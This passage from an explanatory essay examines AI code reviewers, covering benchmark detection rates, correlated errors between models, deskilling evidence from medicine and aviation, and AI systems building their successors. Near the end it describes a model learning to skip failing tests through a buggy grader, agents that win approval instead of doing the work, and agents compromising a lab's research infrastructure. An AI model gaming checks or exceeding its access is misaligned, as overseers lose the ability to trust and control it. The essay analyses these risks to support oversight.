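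Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower scores, with the best systems finding about a third of 174 known defects. This contradicts the higher scores less than it seems to, because they tested older models and used only defects that had got past human review. GPT-5 mini, tested in both studies, found 33.7% of these defects and 33.4% of the bugs that people had missed in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The match may be partly luck, since the model had different instructions in each study.

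Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial reviewer, Google's Gemini Code Assist. On average, three AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer can therefore make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects, so developers' approval of its comments isn't good evidence that it catches bugs.

### False alarms

Every change in both benchmarks contained a defect, so neither study measures how often an AI reviewer objects to a correct change. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change. At most one of these could usually be the known bug, and the others may have been real bugs, minor suggestions or mistakes.

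Teams can adjust how much an AI reviewer reports. According to the transcript of *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, GPT-5 catches more bugs when told to report every possible issue, but a larger share of its findings are wrong or trivial. OpenAI chose to report fewer, more reliable findings so that developers would keep reading them. A team that makes the same choice accepts more missed bugs, which is reasonable if a person also reads the code but risky if the AI reviewer is the last check.

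Good ranking makes the choice easier. Someone who read only Opus 5's top finding on each change would learn about 42% of the known bugs. That share would rise to 63% with three findings, 72% with five and 77% with ten.

### When two reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose a person misses 20% of defects, and an AI reviewer that checks the same changes also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the AI reviewer misses 20% of the defects that the person missed, and only 4% of all defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If it instead misses 60% of the defects that the person missed, 12% of all defects (0.2 × 0.6) get past both.

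The AI reviewer finds 80% of all defects in both cases, but in the second case it does so by finding 90% of the defects that the person catches anyway. Its overall score is therefore a poor measure of how much it adds to the person's review. If the shop's 1,000 changes contain 50 defects, the person alone would let ten through. Adding the AI reviewer would reduce that to two in the first case but only to six in the second.

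Yang and colleagues' results show a moderate overlap between the bugs that people missed and those that AI reviewers missed. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed. People alone missed 50% of all the bugs, while people and Opus 5 together missed 17.9%. If Opus 5 had missed the same share of both groups, the combined figure would have been 14.1%. The overlap makes Opus 5 somewhat less valuable as a second reviewer, but it still caught most of the bugs that people missed.

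This calculation assumes that people review just as well when they can see an AI reviewer's comments. Kamalı and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, which suggests that the comments can draw attention to easier problems. A team could avoid this by having people finish their own review before seeing the comments.

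### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers who let separately written versions of a program vote rely on those versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

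Across a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. People tended to go wrong in the same places because parts of the problem were difficult, not because of the instructions.

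Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some critics had misdescribed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) has since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using five coding tools and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

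Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in programs written in different languages.

Voting still helped, since single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of the improvement, as the other 47 averaged only about 173. Two good programs can outvote a bad one, but voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. Something similar probably applies to review, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is less likely to object to it.

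### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using another company's model for review may not avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. Some of this similarity could come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

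Models also tend to be lenient toward mistakes like their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

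Goel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models that acted as judges favored their own output. If an AI reviewer has the same preference, it could reject a colleague's good fix and accept an agent's worse one.

A panel dilutes one model's preferences, but its votes may contain much less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that would be worth as much as a panel of *k* judges is

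*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula applies the same correction as the design effect for changes that come from one task. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. The judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed.

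Kohli's test was not about code, and people often disagreed about the answers, so the exact numbers won't carry over to code review. Yang and colleagues tried several arrangements on real code reviews, using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Known bugs found | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary review | 57% | $1.80 |
| One review, with instructions to be comprehensive | 63% | $1.60 |
| One review, which a second agent then improves | 60% | $3.60 |
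| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 61% | $6.30 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 60% | $6.20 |
| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62% | $9.80 |

The panels of three found 60% or 61% of the bugs, far below the 92% or so expected from three independent reviewers who each found 57%. Using different models made no clear difference. Some of the shortfall may come from the agent that combined the reviews, which could have discarded correct findings or ranked them below the top five. Still, changing the instructions would have been a better way to catch more bugs than using a panel.

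Reviewers can also share a mistake because they all believe the same explanation. In one task from the Selenium project, all the AI reviewers accepted a false claim about what the code did, which appeared in both a code comment and the description of the change. Giving reviewers different evidence might help in such a case, even if using a different model doesn't. One reviewer could receive the specification without the author's explanation, and another could try to break the running program. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so making them test what they read would probably help a lot.

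### The case for AI review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. An agent can read every change along with the surrounding files, the tests and the project's history, and it is equally thorough at any hour. People can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write, so Monperrus expects human reviewers to end up approving changes without properly checking them, which would offer false reassurance. Under this proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

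A good argument for AI review is that it can cover every change. A careful person who reads a fifth of the shop's 1,000 changes finds eight of the 50 defects. An AI reviewer that reads them all and finds 72% of defects would catch 36, for about $3,000. Even if its detection rate were 25 percentage points lower on the shop's private code, it would catch about 23.

Monperrus offers a weaker answer to the defects that AI reviewers miss: run several agents, perhaps based on different models, and require them to agree. Monperrus's paper has no new data on how many defects escape when agents replace people. But in the same month, Monperrus and two other researchers found that agents' programs share many of their failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without people only for narrow changes that can do little harm.

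AI reviewers can also help people decide what to read. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming pull requests on open-source projects before looking at them. This can save a lot of time even if the agents miss many bugs, because a person still makes the decisions. As with any risk score, people also need to read a random sample of the low-ranked changes.

### Who checks the AI reviewer?

A team could have another AI system check the reviewer, but would then need to know how reliable that system is. Eventually, somebody has to compare the reviewer's verdicts with answers that don't come from a similar model. The simplest source of such answers is a record of escaped defects, but only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organization tracks them.

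People can get them by reading a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer has approved. Suppose the reviewer correctly objects to 40 of the shop's 1,000 changes and approves the other 960. People read 300 of the approved changes and find three defects. That suggests about ten defects among all 960, so the reviewer caught about 40 of 50, or 80%. With only three findings, however, it could plausibly have missed anywhere from two to 28 defects, which would put its detection rate between 95% and 59%. If people miss half of the defects in the sample, the best estimate of the rate falls to 67%.

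The readers shouldn't know that the AI reviewer approved these changes. Even then, their findings will make the AI reviewer seem better than it is if they and the AI tend to miss the same things. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught but 64.2% of those they had missed, so a company that tested it only on bugs its own reviewers found would have overestimated how many it catches. High agreement between human and AI reviewers can be just as misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

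Random checks take a lot of reading because defects are rare. In an example from the same monograph, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, 30 are borderline and 950 are routine. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one would cut the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with 40 items of each kind gives a much better measurement, but its results need adjusting to match ordinary work.

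The table shows the adjustment for a hypothetical reviewer that objects to 80% of the defective items, 25% of the borderline ones and 5% of the routine ones.

| Kind of item | Objections in the test set of 120 | Objections in 1,000 ordinary items |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 32 | 16 |
| Borderline | 10 | 7.5 |
| Routine | 2 | 47.5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 73% | 23% |

The share of objections that are right falls from nearly three-quarters in the test set to less than a quarter in ordinary work, because a much larger share of ordinary changes are sound. Developers who got that many false alarms would probably start ignoring them. A test set without sound changes would not reveal this problem.

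A team can use planted faults for the defective part of the test set. If it plants 100 and the AI reviewer finds 80, the detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from 300 random checks, but it applies to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. If the reviewer's own model invents the faults, it may recognize them easily.

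Old bugs are good test cases for an AI reviewer because they are real mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build a test from their own code's history by giving the reviewer the original version of each change that introduced a bug. The test should include bugs that human reviewers missed and customers later reported. Public bugs are less suitable because the model may have learned about the fix during training. People still need to make random checks to find kinds of defects that nobody thought to test for.

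Some planted faults should go through the ordinary queue unlabeled, because a reviewer may behave differently in an obvious test. The team has to keep a list of these faults outside the agents' reach and block the changes containing them from release, even if the reviewer approves them. Planted faults also show whether the reviewer has stopped running without anyone noticing, which an audit found had happened at the healthcare practice.

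The team should test each new version of the reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that older models had caught, with losses of 8.9% in one comparison. The overall score would not show such a loss, so the team should compare results bug by bug, especially for the kinds that could do the most harm.

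## Do people who stop doing the work lose the ability to judge it?

Random checks and planted faults only help if reviewers can recognize defects. Most people who review agents' code today learned to do this by writing and repairing code for years. As agents take over that work, experienced reviewers may lose the skill and beginners may never develop it.

### Bainbridge's operators

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants that mostly ran themselves while a person watched for trouble. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought people were unreliable, then left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator got little practice running the plant but had to take over when something went wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

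Operators' skills can fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long time spent only watching, the same person may misjudge the timing and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it.

Automation can also keep people from learning the skill in the first place. Bainbridge argued that people develop the knowledge to handle unusual faults only by using it and seeing whether it worked. The people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.

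Even a highly skilled person can be ignorant of a particular system. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this.

These losses probably take very different amounts of time to repair. A good programmer might need a few days to learn an unfamiliar program and a few weeks to recover a rusty skill, but someone who never learned to program would need years.

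Bainbridge also doubted that people could effectively monitor a system that makes better decisions than they do. The computer works too fast for anyone to check each decision, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if a company automated the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgment would be good enough to check them. Bainbridge based this argument on studies of industrial control and aviation, and did not estimate how much skill people lose or how quickly.

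### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of a fading skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The equipment turned the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

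Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before they began using AI, but in 22.4% of those they later examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. It compared two periods, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could be responsible. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes one more likely. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. According to The Hospitalist,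 the researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centers that started with higher rates. Chance could produce this pattern, because a center with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will probably have a lower rate in the next.

If the AI was responsible, the doctors had more likely changed their habits than lost their skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma after 27 years of practice. Doctors who are used to the AI marking suspicious spots may search the screen less actively. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk also suspected overreliance.

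*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table compares the two studies, but the Polish figures are for detection of adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for detection of polyps (growths of any type) of at least five millimeters.

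| Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The apparent gain among the less experienced Norwegian doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 later examinations, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The odds in Poland fell by 31%, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting effect of that size.

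Both results could be right, for several possible reasons. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have picked up a similar change. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but these are too rare for the figures to rule out a moderate fall.

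Most people who review agents' code are closer to the Polish doctors, because they use AI for some work and are supposed to stay alert during the rest. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Scientific American mentions a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI, but that figure doesn't show how common the loss is.

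### Pilots who could still fly but lost track of where they were

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step or recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

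A larger 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann was less reassuring about manual skill. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, so it doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the difference.

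Neither study compared its pilots with similar pilots who had never used automation. Casner's result is still a warning for code review, which depends on tracking what a program is doing and noticing when something is wrong. After a year of supervising agents, a programmer may still be able to write a correct loop but have become worse at working out why a payment system is failing.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

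Some programmers will have used AI since they started learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

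The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This could be because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Those with AI weren't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

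| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

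These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to AI reduced learning, but only weak evidence that asking for explanations prevents this.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't show what people would remember a month later or whether the group with AI would have caught up. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model. They expect agents to reduce learning more, because an agent's user doesn't need to work out what to ask.

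Other studies have had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, though they may have been weaker solvers from the start. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practice mathematics with or without AI. Students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on an exam taken without AI than students who had practiced without it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers largely removed the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practiced without AI.

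Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported a contrary result from Poland in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They followed six new endoscopists, three trained with AI that marked possible polyps and three trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The study covered 6,000 patients, but each group had only three doctors and they were not assigned at random, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

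Still, AI might plausibly help here because the trainees did the whole examination themselves, and the AI corrected their searching by immediately showing them spots they might have missed. The assistant in the Trio experiment, by contrast, could do the entire task.

It is hard to tell how much of this is happening at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover many people but don't measure what they learn. People with very different abilities can also produce the same output. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest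 that the contests' qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and excluded those who used it instead of practice, though the study is observational and can't show this directly.

### Students who didn't know their own program

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people understand a program they have just made with an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

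The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what a piece of it did or what would happen if it changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button to their game, using only the chatbot.

Students with the agent built the first version of the game faster and more accurately, but they understood it much less well. The difference in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. Their advantage largely vanished when they had to extend the game without the agent, even though they started with better code.

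Balepur and colleagues found that, among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension. This comparison probably overstates the agent's harm. A student who reached a given accuracy by hand may well be a better programmer than one who reached it with an agent, and a 12-question quiz on background knowledge can't fully adjust for that difference.

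How students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who sent a new request without reviewing the previous change, though the careful reviewers also knew more to begin with. Even the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group, which suggests that reviewing code doesn't fully replace writing it.

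The study has several limits. The participants were students working for extra credit on a small game, and nobody had told them that questions would follow. Remembering a function's name isn't essential for someone who can look it up. In an ordinary team, too, reviewers have rarely written the code they review. But they can usually ask the colleague who did, whereas when an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody who knows it. Reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey said that even when a person was responsible for a change, that person was less often able to explain it than before.

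Losing knowledge of one program matters most in an emergency. If the shop's payments stop working at night, a capable engineer who has never seen the code has to learn how it works while customers wait. Bainbridge suggested that how serious this is depends on whether the process can be stopped simply and cheaply. If it can, the system can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over quickly. The shop can roll back a faulty page layout and investigate it in the morning, but it can't do that with a fault that has been overwriting addresses for a week.

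Balepur and colleagues also found that students who scored badly on the background quiz produced about as good a first version with the agent as those who scored well, but the students with more background knowledge understood their code better. An employer who looked only at the finished games could not have told which students would be able to explain or check them.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

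Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer," by which they mean that agent systems harm the abilities people need to oversee them.

One argument begins with how much the overseer has to do: follow the agent's plan, tools and actions, and foresee what could go wrong, all while using the agent to get their own work done. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it and repeatedly stops to ask for approval, so people start approving without much thought. They also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or solve problems themselves, which gradually weakens the skills they need to judge what they approve.

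Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it to train or evaluate the next version. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If training rewards such plans, even unintentionally, the next agent will produce more of them, and users will have still less reason to look closely.

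The evidence for the first steps of this argument is stronger than the evidence for the feedback loop at the end. People do tire, and Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent-written changes as they gained experience, though better agents could also explain that. But tiredness, unlike a lost skill, passes after a rest, and much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about overreliance in the moment or comes from people's own reports. They predict the feedback loop but present no case of it. A company could test for it by comparing approvals with a later, independent check of the same work. If approvals rose from one version of the agent to the next while the independent results stayed flat, the agent would be getting better at winning approval but not at the work.

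Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They accept that clearer explanations and records would help, but disagree with those who think these would solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can create false confidence. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports the point about false confidence, since people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the clearer display.

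### Can people learn to judge code without writing it?

People have given up many skills without obvious harm. Most programmers can't read the machine code their compiler produces, and other checks have replaced reading it. A skill is safe to lose if nobody needs it when the automation fails. Writing code from memory may soon be such a skill. Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz partly because they expect syntax details to matter less as AI improves. They tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise AI.

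Judging and making are also different skills, and in some fields people learn to judge things they have never made, as endoscopists do with adenomas. Even pigeons can learn a simple version of this. In 2015, Richard Levenson and colleagues reported training pigeons to tell images of cancerous breast tissue from healthy tissue by rewarding correct answers with food. After about two weeks, the birds were right about 85% of the time, and they did nearly as well on new images. But when they had to classify suspicious masses in mammograms, they memorized the training images and failed on new ones.

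People can also learn problem solving partly by studying finished solutions. John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed in 1985 that algebra students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves. The benefit didn't extend to problems of a different kind. Reviewers face many such problems, because the defects that get through automatic checks are often ones nobody anticipated.

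The evidence on code itself is indirect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants with stronger Python skills fixed more of the silent defects, but those with more experience using AI agents did not. This suggests that knowing how to program helps people judge code. It doesn't show that they have to learn by writing code, because nearly everyone who can program so far learned that way. A proper test would train one group mainly by writing and another mainly by reviewing, for the same number of hours, then compare how many planted defects each found in unfamiliar programs.

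Feedback probably matters more than whether people read or write code. A programmer who writes code finds out within minutes if it doesn't run. The pigeons and the AI-trained endoscopists also learned right away when they had missed something. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did better after they had seen their first results, though some of them may just have become more suspicious. A reviewer who wrongly approves an agent's change may hear about it months later or never. People could perhaps learn to judge code by reading a lot of it if someone told them what they had missed, but most employers don't track what reviewers miss.

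AI can also expand what people can do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills, but the survey didn't test them. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. In the Trio experiment, people with AI rated their own learning lower than people without it did, so learners may have some sense of what they are missing. But that doesn't show whether a developer working outside their usual field would notice a serious mistake.

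### Practicing without the agent

The most obvious remedy is for people to do some of the work without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. A programming team could do the same by having each person complete one task a week without an agent, or diagnose old failures from the original records. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results fit the idea that recent practice preserves a skill.

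The Polish endoscopy study is a reason for caution about relying on unaided practice to preserve skill. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it, yet they found fewer adenomas in those unaided examinations than they had before. Either something other than the AI caused the fall, or practice without feedback isn't enough to prevent it. During an unaided examination, the doctors could not tell which adenomas they had missed.

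Getting people to work without AI is also hard. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings in the next pilot reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. An employer could supervise practice sessions, but would also have to stop penalizing people for working more slowly without AI.

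Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general methods of diagnosis rather than fixed responses. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. A company whose agents rarely fail will probably be tempted to spend less on training.

### Answering before the agent does

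Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar measures with 199 people choosing which ingredient to replace to make a meal healthier. Some saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The second group followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often, but still followed some, and people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The study measured reliance on AI during the task, not whether people kept their skills longer.

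Before looking at the agent's code, a reviewer could spend five minutes writing down what a change should do and where it is likely to go wrong. Writing the whole program first would defeat the purpose of having an agent. For the address feature, the list might include gifts, split deliveries and parcels that have already left. The reviewer would then check the code against that list instead of being guided by the agent's description. Making the list would also give the reviewer some practice in thinking through a design. The idea is promising, but Buçinca's experiment with meals is weak evidence that it would work for code.

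### Explaining the code

People often understand something better after they try to explain it. In a 1994 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, eighth-grade students read a text about blood circulation. Those who had to explain each sentence to themselves learned more than those who read the text twice. The first group produced nothing except explanations, which is encouraging for people who mostly read agents' code.

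Receiving an explanation may be less useful than giving one. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code answered 64% of the comprehension questions correctly, while the nine who translated the requirements into technical terms for the agent answered 74% correctly. The groups are small and overlap, and students may have asked for an explanation because they were already lost. Even so, a person who reads an agent's tidy summary can easily feel they have understood when they haven't.

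A team could ask the person responsible for a change to explain it to a colleague without using AI, including what happens when something fails. In a comprehension audit, outsiders would conduct this as a formal examination. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of such an audit to make people more attentive. They cite 1996 research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully. Those people already felt accountable, so the finding doesn't establish that examining people would make them more careful. An examination would still reveal who can't explain their work, which approval records don't.

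### Training posts for beginners

Exercises for experienced staff don't help people who never learned the job. Beginners used to get practice from simple tasks, such as small fixes and routine tests, which agents now do quickly and cheaply. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper about a program that pairs newcomers with open-source projects, argues that AI disrupts this route into the profession and makes mentors more important.

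A training post would pay beginners to do work that an agent could do faster, while an experienced person corrected them. The endoscopists in Orzeszko and colleagues' study had to complete at least 500 supervised examinations before working alone, and both groups then exceeded the recommended minimum detection rate of 25%. Supervised practice can therefore produce competent judges with or without AI, but the study had no group that trained without supervision. In software, beginners might get AI hints only after trying a task themselves, as with the tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested.

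The company would also need to test what its beginners have learned, because the work they do with an agent shows little about their own skill. It could ask each of them to find planted defects in unfamiliar code without AI, and repeat the test every few months. Giving experienced reviewers the same test would show whether they are getting worse.

The main obstacle is that the company pays for the training but may not benefit from it. A beginner takes up an experienced colleague's time for years and can then leave for a competitor that trained nobody. Each company saves money by hiring people who already know how to judge code, but if every company does this, there will eventually be too few of them to hire.

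## What changes when AI systems build the next AI systems?

The companies that make coding agents also use them to build their next models. The agents write training code, run experiments and analyze the results. If people could no longer judge this work, it would matter more at these companies than at an online shop, because a mistake can become part of the model that writes and checks later code.

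### How a flaw gets from code into a model

An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually change the lines that cause it. Training an AI model, by contrast, adjusts a huge number of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model does well at its tasks, and nobody can read those settings the way a programmer reads code.

Suppose an agent writes the program that scores a model's answers during training, and a bug gives full marks to code that skips a failing test. Over many rounds, the model learns to skip tests. An engineer could repair the scoring program in a minute, but the model would keep the habit. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company may not be able to detect such a flaw at all, and that removing it requires costly retraining.

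If the company then uses the model to write and review code for its successor, the habit of skipping tests could spread. A reviewer that treats skipped tests as normal won't object when the same bug appears again. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo its work, so someone would have to recheck everything it wrote or approved. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often a flaw spreads this way.

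Checking a new model only at release would be too late, because laboratories use new models internally first. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused one type of training on the models it planned to release next.

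### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular public reporting on the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of it and did none of it fully autonomously.

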